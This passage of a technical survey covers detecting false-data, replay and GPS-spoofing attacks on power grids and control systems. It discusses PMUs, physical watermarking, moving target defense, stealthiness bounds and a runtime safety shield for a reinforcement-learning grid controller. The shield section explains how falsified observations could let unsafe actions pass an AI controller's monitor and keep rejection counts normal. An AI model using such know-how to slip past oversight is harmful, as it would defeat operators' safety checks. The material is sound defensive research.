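Phasor measurement units share a clock, normally the GPS time signal, so their angle measurements can be compared across the grid. Each unit directly measures the grid's state at its own bus, as Follum (2024) explains in *Phasor Measurement Units (PMU) and Wide Area Monitoring Systems (WAMS)*. It reports 30 to 60 times a second, far more often than ordinary meters. North America has more than 2,500 of these units, according to El Mrabet and Ranganathan (2026) in *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*.

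*Minimum Sparsity of Unobservable Power Network Attacks* (Zhao, Goldsmith and Poor, 2016) calculates how many tamper-proof phasor measurement units an operator would need to detect an attacker who physically changes generation and demand but does not falsify readings. On seven test grids with 30 to 3,012 buses, units at an average of 31% of the buses were enough to expose every attack. In these tests, each unit also measured the currents on all the lines at its bus, which reveals the voltage angles at neighboring buses.

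Until Zhao and colleagues had added enough units for full coverage, the smallest hidden attack on the 30-bus grid never had to involve more than three buses. Many attacks had the same size, so eliminating one left others. However, the greatest potential impact of these smallest attacks fell quickly as the number of units grew.

Cost is one reason operators do not install units everywhere. *Deployment of Synchrophasor Systems* (Young, Silverstein and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Department of Energy, gives average costs of $40,000 to $180,000 per unit. According to a notice added in 2016, these figures are obsolete because costs had fallen significantly, but the findings about what drives costs remain valid. The hardware was typically less than 5% of the total. Communications had the largest effect on cost, and one utility reported that having to upgrade them multiplied its installation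 costs by seven. Another estimated that the security requirements for units used in operating decisions doubled the cost. A unit secure enough to check other meters against is therefore likely to be among the more expensive.

The shared clock is also a weakness. On a 60-hertz grid, the voltage completes a cycle every 16.7 milliseconds, so a clock error of 100 microseconds changes the measured angle by about 2 degrees. El Mrabet and Ranganathan describe an experiment where false GPS signals shifted a unit's clock by microseconds, enough to exceed the phase error the standards allow. Encrypting the unit's messages does not prevent this, because the angle is already wrong when the unit sends it. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grids to GPS Spoofing*, Risbud, Gatsis and Taha (2018) developed a method that estimates the grid's state and the effect of the false signals together, so an operator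 can correct for them.

The readings also have to cross a network. *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) studied false data in the phasor readings that controllers use to damp power swings between regions. Detectors trained on normal operation reduced the attacker's objective by 15.5% to 55%, but in every case some attacks could still evade them.

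Trusting a compromised device can be worse than trusting none. Suppose three meters measure the same flow. Two correctly read 10, while the third, which the operator has marked as protected, reads 13. The residual test would normally discard the 13, but because of the mark, the software keeps it and discards the two correct readings. To catch this, the operator needs redundancy among the protected readings, which means protecting more than N − 1 readings.

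### Load forecasts

A load forecast is a cheaper independent check, because operators already predict demand from data such as the weather, the calendar and past consumption. If the estimated state implies a very different demand from the forecast, either something unusual has happened or some readings are false.

*Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack on Power System State Estimation*, a 2015 paper, showed that hidden false data could cause a real line overload on a simulated 24-bus grid. Overloads were much harder to cause when the false data could shift apparent demand only mildly, but some of these attacks still succeeded. The paper suggests using accurate load statistics to limit the attacker's options further.

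The operator has to compare demand with the forecast at each bus, because false readings can make demand appear to move from one bus to another without changing the total. Forecasts for a single bus are usually less accurate than forecasts for the whole grid, and a false shift smaller than the normal forecasting error will look ordinary.

The forecast must also be out of the attacker's reach. In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) altered the input data of forecasting programs with very little knowledge of the programs. On a 14-bus grid, the false forecasts were likely to cause customers to lose power. If a forecast is based on archived meter readings, an attacker could also shift it by slowly falsifying those readings.

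### True and inferred safety cost

An operator who monitors safety directly has to ask the same question about where the data come from. The *true safety cost* counts violations in the real system. The *inferred safety cost* is the figure that a monitor calculates from the readings it receives:

$$C_{\text{true}}=\sum_t c(s_t),\qquad C_{\text{inferred}}=\sum_t c(\hat{s}_t)$$

Here s_t is the real state at step t, ŝ_t is the state that the readings imply, and c is the cost rule. The two totals are equal if the readings are accurate. For a vehicle with a speed limit of 60 and a cost of 1 for each step above it, they can differ as follows:

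| Situation | Real speed | Reported speed | Task score | Inferred cost per step | True cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 55 | 55 | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Speeding, accurate readings | 70 | 70 | Normal or high | 1 | 1 |
| Speeding, false readings | 70 | 55 | Normal or high | 0 | 1 |

A supervisor who watches only for low task scores misses the speeding in both cases. Monitoring the inferred cost as well reveals the speeding only if the readings are accurate. If they are false, the supervisor needs a measurement of the true cost that does not depend on them.

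The high costs in the simulated-robot experiments were true costs, because the simulator calculated them from the robots' real motion. A supervisor who calculated cost from the altered observations might have seen fewer violations. If the falsification is small, a stricter limit can catch the violations it would hide. For example, if the reported speed is wrong by at most 2, treating every reported speed above 58 as a violation catches every real speed above 60, but also causes some false alarms. A stricter limit does not work against an unobservable attack on the grid, because such an attack can shift the estimate by any amount in the linear model.

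An independent measurement needs a sensor that the attacker cannot alter and a separate route to the monitor. The sensor could be a roadside speed camera for the vehicle or a secure current meter on a power line. Such a meter would have revealed the hidden overloads in the 2015 simulations.

No single sensor can directly measure whether a power grid would survive the loss of a line. The closest substitute is a set of protected readings large enough to determine the grid's entire state.

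### A grid controller with a safety shield

A *runtime safety shield* checks a controller's proposed actions and blocks those that look unsafe. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one on simulated grids. A learned policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line, and the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. It accepts the action a_t only if

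$$\max_{\ell}\ \rho_\ell\big(f(s_t,a_t)\big)\le \rho_{\max}$$

Here f is the model of the grid, and ρ_ℓ is the load on line ℓ as a fraction of its limit. The threshold ρ_max is 1 or slightly less. If the action fails the test, the shield replaces it with a more cautious one, such as doing nothing.

Malik trained the policies on a 14-bus grid and also ran them on a larger grid without retraining. Runs lasted at most 200 steps. The hierarchical policy in the table chooses broad goals for the grid's layout, while the simple policy chooses individual actions.

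| Test | Controller | Average steps completed | Average peak line load | Rejected actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, with a line outage | Simple policy, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 14 buses, with a line outage | Simple policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| 14 buses, with a line outage | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Larger grid | Simple policy, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
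| Larger grid | Hierarchical policy, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Larger grid | Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the shield tripled the time that the simple policy kept the grid running. But the average peak load was still 1.14, well over the limit. This is hard to reconcile with Malik's claim that the shield guarantees safety regardless of the policy's quality. A shield can only choose among the available actions, and after an outage all of them may lead to an overload. Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead may not be enough to prevent overloads that develop later.

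On the larger grid, the simple policy without a shield had a peak load of 0.88, about the same as the full system's 0.87. That test therefore provides little evidence about the shield's value, although the shield did lower the hierarchical policy's peak load from 0.98.

Malik did not test false readings. The shield received the complete, correct state from the simulator and used the simulator's own model to predict the next step. A real shield would have to use an estimated state and an approximate model. Suppose a line carries 95% of its limit, but false readings put it at 70%. If a proposed action adds 10 percentage points, the shield predicts 80% and accepts the action, but the real load rises to 105%.

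The shield is more useful if an attacker has tampered with the policy but not with the shield's readings, because it can then block many of the unsafe actions and its rejection count serves as a warning. Malik interprets frequent rejections as a sign that the policy does not fit the safety limits. The normal count varies by grid (0.25 and 12.4 in the table), so an operator would have to set a separate alarm threshold for each one. If the attacker has falsified the policy's observations, the count can still reveal the attack as long as the shield gets protected readings by a separate route. A shield that shares the policy's false readings may accept the unsafe actions, and the count would stay normal.

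## Detection by deliberately changing the system

In *active detection*, an operator changes the system in a way that must show up in genuine readings, then checks for the effect. For example, a driver who suspects that the speedometer has stuck can brake briefly and see whether the reading falls. The residual tests and learned detectors described so far only check the readings that arrive, so they can miss false readings that look normal. Active detection may catch these if they fail to respond to the operator's change.

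### Old readings sent again

In a *replay attack*, an attacker records a plant's sensor readings during normal operation and later sends them to the control center in place of the current ones. *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (Weerakkody, Ozel and Sinopoli, 2017) cites Stuxnet, the malware that attacked uranium enrichment facilities in Iran, as an example. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) notes that a plant in a steady state produces readings with the same statistics at any time. Old readings therefore pass a static residual test as easily as new ones.

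A dynamic monitor predicts each reading from earlier readings and the controller's commands. Once the recording replaces the real readings, the controller bases its commands on a state estimated from the recording. The recording soon determines both the commands and the predictions, so the predictions match the false readings and the monitor doesn't detect the attack.

Yaghooti, Romagnoli and Sinopoli (2021), in *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems*, explain when this happens. Suppose that when the replay begins, the monitor's estimate differs by ζ from its estimate at the start of the recording. After i steps the difference is 𝒜ⁱζ, where

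$$\mathcal{A}=(A+BL)(I-KC)$$

As before, A describes the plant's motion and C describes its sensors. B describes the effect of commands. L is the controller's rule for turning the estimated state into a command, and K determines how strongly each new reading corrects the estimate.

If 𝒜 is stable, its powers shrink toward zero. With one state variable and 𝒜 = 0.5, less than a thousandth of the initial difference remains after ten steps. The residuals are then the same as when the attacker made the recording, so the chi-squared test raises alarms only at its normal false-alarm rate. If 𝒜 is unstable, the difference grows until the test raises an alarm. An operator could in principle choose L and K to make 𝒜 unstable, but in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection*, Chen, Cecilia and colleagues (2026) warn that a replay attack might then destabilize the whole system.

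### Adding a watermark

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a different remedy in 2009, which engineers call a *physical watermark*. At each step, the controller calculates its normal command u*, draws a random number Δu with mean zero and variance Q, and sends the sum:

$$u_k=u_k^{*}+\Delta u_k$$

The monitor also receives the random number and includes its effect in the prediction. In normal operation, the watermark changes the readings and the prediction equally, so it doesn't increase the residual. In a replay, the readings contain the effects of old random numbers, while the prediction is based on new ones.

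The monitor can then run the ordinary chi-squared test. Once a replay has continued for a while, the average test statistic per step rises from m, the number of sensors, to

$$m+2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(C^{T}\mathcal{P}^{-1}C\,\mathcal{U}\big),\qquad \mathcal{U}=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\mathcal{A}^{i}BQB^{T}(\mathcal{A}^{i})^{T}$$

Here 𝒫 is the normal covariance of the residual, 𝒰 is the watermark variance that builds up in the monitor's estimate, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The factor of 2 appears because the old and new random numbers both contribute to the mismatch.

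In the example with 𝒜 = 0.5, suppose B and C are both 1. Then 𝒰 is 4/3 of Q, and with a watermark that has three-eighths of the residual's normal variance, a replay raises the average from 1 to 2. Over 20 steps, the total averages 20 in normal operation and 40 during a replay. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is about 31.

The watermark makes control worse, because it disturbs the plant all the time, whether or not anyone is attacking. Engineers often measure control performance with a cost J that penalizes large commands and deviations from the target. The watermark raises this cost to

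$$J'=J+\mathrm{tr}\big[(U+B^{T}SB)\,Q\big]$$

where U is the penalty on commands and S measures the future cost of a deviation. The extra cost and the rise in the test statistic are both proportional to Q, so an operator who wants twice the rise must accept twice the extra cost.

An operator can detect attacks better, for the same loss of control performance, by choosing where to add the randomness. Liu and colleagues prove that, by their measure of detection, the best watermark puts all of it into one fixed combination of the plant's inputs. They allowed a 10% loss of performance in one simulation and 5% in another, which modelled a chemical process with 4 inputs and 10 outputs. Their algorithm had to learn how the process behaved while it was running. After about a week of simulated operation, the algorithm's test statistic closely tracked the ideal one, even though the algorithm assumed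 a simpler process than the real one. The learning period has to be free of attacks, or the algorithm would learn from false readings.

The interval between readings also affects detection. In the model of Yaghooti and colleagues, very short intervals make each reading so noisy that the watermark is lost. Longer intervals make control worse, which eventually hurts detection as well. For a simulated hovering four-rotor drone, detection was best with a reading every 0.1 seconds, but the control cost was 38% higher than with a reading every 0.01 seconds. At 0.04 seconds it was only 10% higher, so an operator might reasonably prefer that interval despite the weaker detection.

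### Looking for the watermark directly

The chi-squared test detects any mismatch between readings and prediction, whatever its cause. Weerakkody and colleagues use a test that checks specifically for the watermark. The monitor simulates how the plant would respond to the watermark alone, multiplies each expected response by the actual reading's deviation from normal, and adds up the products. If the expected responses are +2, −1 and +1 and the deviations are +2.2, −0.7 and +0.9, the total is 6. Readings unrelated to the current watermark give a total that averages zero, so a low total is suspicious.

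In simulations of randomly generated systems, this correlation test detected replays better than the chi-squared test at extra control costs between 15% and 105%. Weerakkody and colleagues also tried withholding more than half of the commands at random, which gives the monitor a second pattern to look for. This improved detection, most clearly at moderate control costs, but detection took longer. The simulated systems were stable without control, and an unstable system might not tolerate so many missing commands.

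Running both the chi-squared test and the correlation test can help an operator distinguish a fault from a replay. A replay triggers both tests, but a constant error in a simulated sensor triggered only the chi-squared test, because the faulty readings still responded to the watermark.

### Watermarks for nonlinear systems

These formulas hold for linear systems. In a nonlinear system, the exact distribution of the residual is usually hard to calculate, so Chen and colleagues assume that the noise never exceeds a known limit. They then calculate the highest value the test statistic can reach in normal operation and the lowest value it can take during a replay. If the second value is higher than the first, a threshold between them gives no false alarms and no missed detections.

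The watermark must not repeat itself, or the current signal could match the one in the recording. Chen and colleagues tried a chaotic signal, which follows a fixed rule but never repeats, and a signal that switches at random between two values. They ran each design 1,000 times on a simulated one-joint robot arm. A higher disturbance limit in the table lets the watermark move the arm further from its normal path. The "joint design" optimizes the watermark, the controller and the state estimator together.

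| Watermark | Disturbance limit | Replays detected, initial design | Replays detected, joint design | Average delay, initial and joint design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 4 | 100% | 100% | 3.8 s and 1.9 s |
| Chaotic | 1 | 87.4% | 97.3% | 10.3 s and 8.3 s |
| Random switching | 4 | 100% | 100% | 1.2 s and 0.7 s |
| Random switching | 1 | 69.5% | 99.6% | 13.2 s and 6.0 s |

With the stricter limit, the initial design missed up to 30% of replays. The joint design detected most of these without relaxing the limit, but its slowest detections still took almost 30 seconds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the older, exact calculations can work better for linear systems with normally distributed noise.

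### Changing the grid's reactances

Unlike a watermark, which changes the commands, *moving target defense* changes the system itself. In power grids, it usually uses devices that alter the *reactance* of transmission lines (their opposition to alternating current). Operators already use these devices to steer power flows. In the linear model, the flow on a line is the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by its reactance. Changing reactances therefore changes the matrix H that relates the grid's state to its readings.

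Suppose two identical lines connect the same two buses, with a meter on each. The flows must be equal, so an attacker can add 3 to both readings without creating a mismatch. The operator then raises the second line's reactance by 25%, so it must carry 80% as much power as the first. If the true flows are now 10 and 8, the same false data change the readings to 13 and 11. But a flow of 13 on the first line requires 10.4 on the second. With a normal meter error of 0.1, this mismatch adds about 22 to the test statistic, which has a 5% threshold of 3.84. Raising both reactances by 25% would not have exposed the false data, because the flows would still have to be equal.

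On a graph with one axis per meter, the consistent readings form a straight line through zero. The line points along (1, 1) before the change and (1, 0.8) afterward, and these directions are about 6 degrees apart. The mismatch equals the length of the false data vector multiplied by the sine of this angle. In a larger grid, the consistent readings form a set with many dimensions, and several angles separate the old set from the new one.

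In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018) chose reactances that make this angle large enough at the lowest operating cost. They simulated a 14-bus grid in which 6 of the 20 lines had devices that could change reactance by up to 50%, and generated 1,000 random attacks that fitted the old reactances. At an angle of 0.44 radians (about 25 degrees), 97% of the attacks had a detection probability above 0.95, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

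Earlier versions of the defense chose the changes at random. Lakshminarayana and Yau tried 500 random changes, and fewer than 10% of them detected 90% of attacks with a probability of at least 0.9. They had kept the changes within 2% of the optimal value, as earlier work did, so this restriction may explain part of the poor result.

A four-bus example shows how a change can fail to expose an attack. The researchers changed one line's reactance by 20% and tested two attacks that were consistent with the original grid. They left out meter noise, so any residual above zero revealed an attack. Generation cost $11,500 before the change.

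| Line changed | Residual, first attack | Residual, second attack | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.82 | 0 | $11,626 |
| 2 | 2.87 | 0 | $11,595 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.87 | $11,514 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.82 | $11,540 |

The paper gives the cost for line 2 as $15,950, but its figures for the generators' output imply $11,595. Every change exposed one attack and missed the other completely. The operator does not know which attack to expect, so the cheapest change, to line 3, could miss it.

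### Grids that a reactance change cannot fully cover

Lakshminarayana and Yau show that every old attack would be as detectable as possible if the old and new sets of consistent readings were at right angles. They say that the limits of the devices may prevent this, but on the 14-bus grid no device could achieve it. In the linear model, the flows on the 20 lines determine all the readings, so the readings lie in a 20-dimensional space. Each set of consistent readings has 13 dimensions, one for each unknown angle in the state. Two such sets must therefore share at least six dimensions, and false data in the shared part fit both models whatever the reactances are.

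The 97% detection rate does not contradict this, because a randomly chosen attack almost never lies entirely in the shared part. But it is little evidence that the method would detect an attack that does lie there. Lakshminarayana and Yau define their measure as the smallest angle between the two sets, which would always be zero on this grid because the sets share a part. The positive values they report must therefore be a different angle, probably the largest.

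A reactance change can expose at most as many dimensions of false data as the grid has independent loops, seven in this case. It exposes nothing in a network without loops, because it only rescales the angle differences that correspond to the same flows. Operators need protected sensors or some other check for the parts of a grid outside any loop.

### The cost of changing a grid

Grid operators normally choose the cheapest combination of generators and reactances that respects the line limits. A defensive change moves the grid away from this optimum. For the 14-bus grid at 6 p.m., raising the share of attacks detected with high probability from 80% to 90% increased the added generation cost from 0.96% to 2.31%. The added cost was lower when demand was low, because the lines had spare capacity and the same generators could keep running.

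Lakshminarayana and Yau compare the defense to insurance, citing earlier work in which an undetected attack raised generation costs by up to 28% and caused lines to trip. But the operator pays the premium all the time. On generation costs alone, a constant premium of 2.31% would pay for itself only if such attacks were under way more than 8% of the time. The actual case for the defense is stronger, because the premium falls at night and a tripped line can cost far more than expensive generation.

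The protection is also temporary, because an attacker can gradually work out the new reactances from the readings. Lakshminarayana and Yau cite research in which this took 500 to 1,000 readings on a 14-bus grid. With readings 5 to 10 seconds apart, they estimate that it would take a few hours and suggest hourly changes. But 500 readings at 5-second intervals take only about 42 minutes, so the attacker would know the current reactances for the last 18 minutes of each hour. The estimate assumes that every reading provides independent information, but consecutive readings from a real grid are similar, so learning would probably take longer.

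### Varying the changes

If the operator always makes the same change under similar conditions, an attacker who has learned it can reuse that knowledge. Xiao and Weng (2026) point out in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* that most existing methods have this weakness because they calculate a single best plan for each operating condition. In October 2026 they presented a generative model that produces several good plans for the same condition. The model selects which lines to change, sets the size of each change, and then adjusts the changes together.

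Xiao and Weng trained it on 70,000 plans, which they obtained by running the 2018 method repeatedly from random starting points. The training gave more weight to plans that combined good detection with low cost. These are the results on a 118-bus grid, for attacks that fitted the grid before the change:

| Method | Attacks detected | Added operating cost | Plans with a workable power flow | Time per plan |
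|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method | 95.69% | $5,300 per hour | 97.7% | 19.5 s |
| Generative model | 98.54% | $1,700 per hour | 94.3% | 0.59 s |

The new model was better on detection, cost and speed, but roughly one in eighteen of its plans does not work, and the operator would have to screen those out. Some of the improvement probably comes from learning from many solutions. An operator with enough computing time could also run the 2018 method from many starting points and keep the best result.

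Having several plans is useful even without an attacker, since some devices may be busy controlling power flows. With about 20% of the devices unavailable, the model still had a usable plan in about 80% of cases, compared with roughly 25% for the 2018 method. The operator can also choose at random among the workable plans to make the defense harder to learn. Xiao and Weng report that this kind of variation made attackers less effective. Choosing at random also means sometimes using a plan that is not the best available.

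Changing power settings instead of reactances could bring active detection to local networks without loops. Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, consider companies that manage many small generators and batteries for their owners. Such a company usually has no model of the local grid. It can make small secret changes to the output of some devices and check whether the voltage at others responds as expected:

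$$\Delta V\approx x_p\,\Delta P+x_q\,\Delta Q+e$$

ΔP and ΔQ are the changes in *active* power, which does useful work, and *reactive* power, which flows back and forth and affects voltage. ΔV is the voltage response, and e is ordinary fluctuation. The company estimates the sensitivities x_p and x_q from earlier responses, so it does not need a map of the lines. Falsifying the voltage readings, altering the commands or delaying the messages may weaken or remove the expected response. The method relies on small changes and stable conditions, because the sensitivities change when the grid does. Algikar and colleagues use reinforcement learning to choose changes that are large enough to detect but do not disturb operations unnecessarily.

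### An attacker who knows everything

Pasqualetti and colleagues prove a result that seems to rule out watermarking. If an attacker knows everything about a linear system, including any signal that the operator adds, the added signal does not help the monitor detect attacks. The readings during an undetectable attack, y(x₁, u, t), match some normal readings, y(x₂, 0, t). In a linear system, an added signal contributes the same response g(t) to both:

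$$y(x_1,u,t)+g(t)=y(x_2,0,t)+g(t)$$

The two sides are still equal, so an attack that was undetectable without the signal remains undetectable with it.

Watermarking still detects replays because the attacker in those studies does not know the signal. A recording would otherwise match a possible normal history of the plant, but with a watermark, normal readings must contain the response to the current random numbers, and the recording contains the response to old ones. An undetectable attack still exists, consistent with the proof, because an attacker who knew the current numbers could correct the difference, but an attacker who does not know them cannot carry it out.

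The watermarking studies depend on the attacker's knowledge being limited. Weerakkody and colleagues assume that the attacker can falsify every reading but cannot read the commands. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the system, reasoning that replay attacks are attractive mainly because they require no such knowledge.

Weerakkody and colleagues note that even when the watermark is secret, an attacker with a model of the plant can add false data to the genuine readings, which leaves the watermark in place. If a reading should rise by 0.2 in response to the watermark and the attacker adds 3, it rises by 3.2 and still contains the expected 0.2. If the false data fit the model, they trigger neither the correlation test nor the chi-squared test. Otherwise they trigger only the chi-squared test, and an operator could mistake the attack for a faulty sensor. A normal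 correlation test result is therefore good evidence that the readings are current, but not that they are correct.

Encryption can close part of this gap. An attacker who cannot decrypt a reading cannot add a chosen amount to it and has to replace it completely. The replacement is unrelated to the current watermark, so the correlation test can detect it. Encryption does not help if the reading is already wrong when the sensor sends it, as with false GPS signals.

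Moving target defense can catch false data added to genuine readings if the data fit only the old reactances. An attacker who knows the new reactances can make false data that fit until the operator changes the reactances again. A watermark changes at every step, so learning its past values does not reveal the next one. An operator could use both methods, but neither would stop an attacker who knows the current reactances and can add matching false data to genuine readings. The operator would therefore still need some readings that the attacker cannot alter.

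## How much harm an attack can do while hidden

The bounds for the chi-squared and CUSUM tests are limits on the damage an attack can do while hidden, but each applies to only one detector, and another detector might do better. Control theorists have also derived limits that hold for every possible detector.

### A limit for every detector

A detector that raises an alarm all the time catches every attack, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, therefore compare the two. They call an attack *ε-stealthy* if, for every detector and at every time t,

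$$p_D(t)-p_F(t)\le\varepsilon$$

Here p_D is the probability of an alarm during the attack, and p_F is the probability in normal operation. If ε is 0.02, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate has a detection rate of at most 3%. If p_D − p_F is never above zero for any detector, the attack is *strictly stealthy*, and no detector does better than a random guess that ignores the readings.

Nobody can check every detector one by one, but it is enough to compare the statistics of the readings with and without the attack. The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

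$$D=\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

Here y is the whole record of readings so far, q(y) is its probability density during the attack, and p(y) is its density in normal operation. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is how many times more likely the record is under attack than without one. D is the average logarithm of this ratio during the attack, so it measures how much evidence the attack leaves. It is zero if the readings have the same probability distribution with and without the attack.

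Khazraei and Pajic use a theorem that is equivalent to

$$p_D-p_F\le\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$$

The bound applies to every detector because they all use the same readings, and no calculation can detect a difference that isn't in them.

Suppose a sensor has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack shifts every reading by 0.1. Each independent reading then adds 0.005 to D. The last two columns give the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

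| Number of readings | D | Upper bound from D | Best possible detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 7 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 63 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.7 | 89 |

A single reading is almost useless for detecting the attack, but a thousand readings reveal it fairly reliably. At one reading every 4 seconds, collecting them takes a little over an hour. A real monitor would do worse than the best possible detector because it wouldn't know exactly what shift to look for.

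### Evidence that builds up over time

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, use the term ε-stealthy for a weaker condition. They consider detectors that catch at least some fixed share of attacks, such as 95%. As the record of readings gets longer, a good detector can keep that detection rate with fewer and fewer false alarms. An attack is ε-stealthy in their sense if no such detector's false-alarm rate can fall exponentially at a rate faster than ε per reading:

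$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\ -\frac{1}{k}\ln p_F(k)\le\varepsilon$$

The constant shift of 0.1 meets this condition with ε = 0.005, no matter how long it lasts. In the long run, the best detector's false-alarm rate falls by a factor of about 150 with every further 1,000 readings. Under Khazraei and Pajic's definition, however, the attack is not ε-stealthy for any ε below 1, because the best detector eventually catches it almost every time with almost no false alarms.

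Khazraei and Pajic's ε limits the total advantage that a detector can ever gain, while Bai and colleagues' ε limits how fast evidence arrives, so a small value means slow detection. An operator who reads that an attack is ε-stealthy needs to know which definition applies, because only the first rules out detecting the attack by waiting for more data.

### The trade-off between hiding and damage

Bai and colleagues calculated how much an attacker can damage the state estimate at a given ε. They measure damage by the average squared error in the monitor's predictions of what the sensors should read, relative to the residual's normal variance. If E₀ is this error in normal operation and N is the number of sensors, the long-run error E under attack satisfies

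$$E\le E_0+N\big[\delta(\varepsilon/N)-1\big],\qquad \delta(x)=1+2x+\ln\delta(x)$$

where δ(x) is the larger solution of the second equation. The table applies the formula to one sensor. The last column gives the number of readings before the total divergence reaches 5, the value at which the best detector in the earlier example was 89 percentage points ahead. It is only a rough guide to detection time.

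| ε per reading | Largest added error | Readings until the divergence reaches 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.045 | 10,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.15 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 10 |

A strictly stealthy attack (ε = 0) adds no error. When ε is small, the added error is proportional to the square root of ε, so an attack that leaves a hundredth as much evidence as another can still add about a tenth as much error.

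Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks*, turn the calculation around. They start with a given amount of harm, measured as the change in the system's real state, and find the least evidence that any attack causing it must leave. Their system has one state variable and is stable without control. In the simplest case, where successive readings are uncorrelated, the smallest divergence per reading is

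$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[r-\ln(1+r)\big]$$

where r is the variance that the attack adds to the readings, divided by their normal variance. An attack that doubles the variance has r = 1 and must leave at least 0.15 per reading, so the total reaches 5 after about 33 readings.

This version is more useful to an operator, who can start from the smallest error that would matter and work out how soon an attack of that size must become detectable. The monitor can then miss smaller attacks without much harm. Such a cap works best when harm requires a large error at one moment, as in a collision. It works less well when small losses add up, as with wasted fuel, because a small attack can continue for much longer.

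Bai and colleagues assume that the plant is linear with normally distributed noise and has no zero dynamics, which excludes cases like the two tanks whose total volume is the only measurement. They also assume that the attacker replaces the controller's commands but cannot alter the sensor readings. They show that an attack can reach the cap in some systems, and that the attacker then needs to know only the model and the normal commands. Knowing the plant's state in real time would not increase the damage, so keeping it secret does not lower the cap.

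### When staying hidden does not limit the damage

If an attacker falsifies every sensor reading, there may be no limit to the harm the attack can do while hidden. Khazraei and Pajic prove this for systems that are unstable without control but stable with it, such as a pole balanced on end. An attacker who knows the system well can push its real state arbitrarily far from normal while keeping ε as close to zero as they like. The controller's estimate converges to what it would have been without the attack, so it doesn't reveal the deviation.

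This extends the earlier warning about unstable processes from the chi-squared and CUSUM tests to every detector that relies on the same readings. Instability alone does not remove the cap. One of Bai and colleagues' examples is also unstable, but the cap on its estimation error still holds because its sensor readings are not falsified. This difference is a strong reason to protect at least some sensors.

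A smaller ε may delay the damage, but a deviation in an unstable linear system grows exponentially, so an operator cannot count on a long delay.

The residual test on a power grid may also let an attacker stay hidden without limiting the harm. In the linear model, false data of any size leave the residual unchanged if they are consistent with the grid's equations. *Analyzing the Impact of AC False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) describes a trade-off in a nonlinear model, where slight changes to the estimated state gave smaller residuals but had less impact on the grid.

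### From a wrong estimate to an overloaded line

In a grid, the most studied way for a wrong estimate to lead to physical harm is through *economic dispatch*, a program that regularly calculates the cheapest generator settings that meet demand and keep lines within their limits. It takes the demand at each bus from the estimated state.

Suppose a line carries its limit of 100 megawatts because it connects a cheap generator to a city. If false readings show a flow of 90 megawatts, the program calculates that the line has 10 megawatts to spare and increases the cheap generator's output. This raises the estimated flow to 100 megawatts and the real flow to 110.

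Such a re-dispatch caused the hidden overload on a 24-bus grid in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*. The attack was planned on a linear model but also worked in a more realistic nonlinear simulation. In *Vulnerability Assessment of Large-scale Power Systems to False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) then showed that larger grids can be vulnerable too, finding attacks that overloaded lines on a 118-bus grid and on a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 buses.

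These results depend on how the dispatch program handles possible outages. Real grids usually follow the *N-1 reliability* rule, which requires that no limit be broken if any single component fails. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (Chu, Pinceti and colleagues, 2021) describes how control centers apply it. After each state estimate, contingency analysis simulates the loss of one component at a time and lists the lines that would then be overloaded or close to it. The dispatch program adds limits for these cases when it chooses the generator settings.

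For example, suppose two identical lines run side by side, each with a limit of 100 megawatts. Together they could carry 200, but if one failed, the other would have to carry everything. The N-1 rule therefore limits the total to 100, or 50 on each line. If an attack causes the program to send 110 megawatts, each line carries 55 and neither is overloaded. An overload occurs only if one line fails, because the other then carries 110.

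### An attack on a simulated Texas grid

In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this on a synthetic grid covering Texas, with 2,000 buses and 3,210 *branches* (lines and transformers). Two of the researchers, Lalitha Sankar and Oliver Kosut, had also written the 2015 paper that found the 24-bus overload, so they were qualifying their own earlier work.

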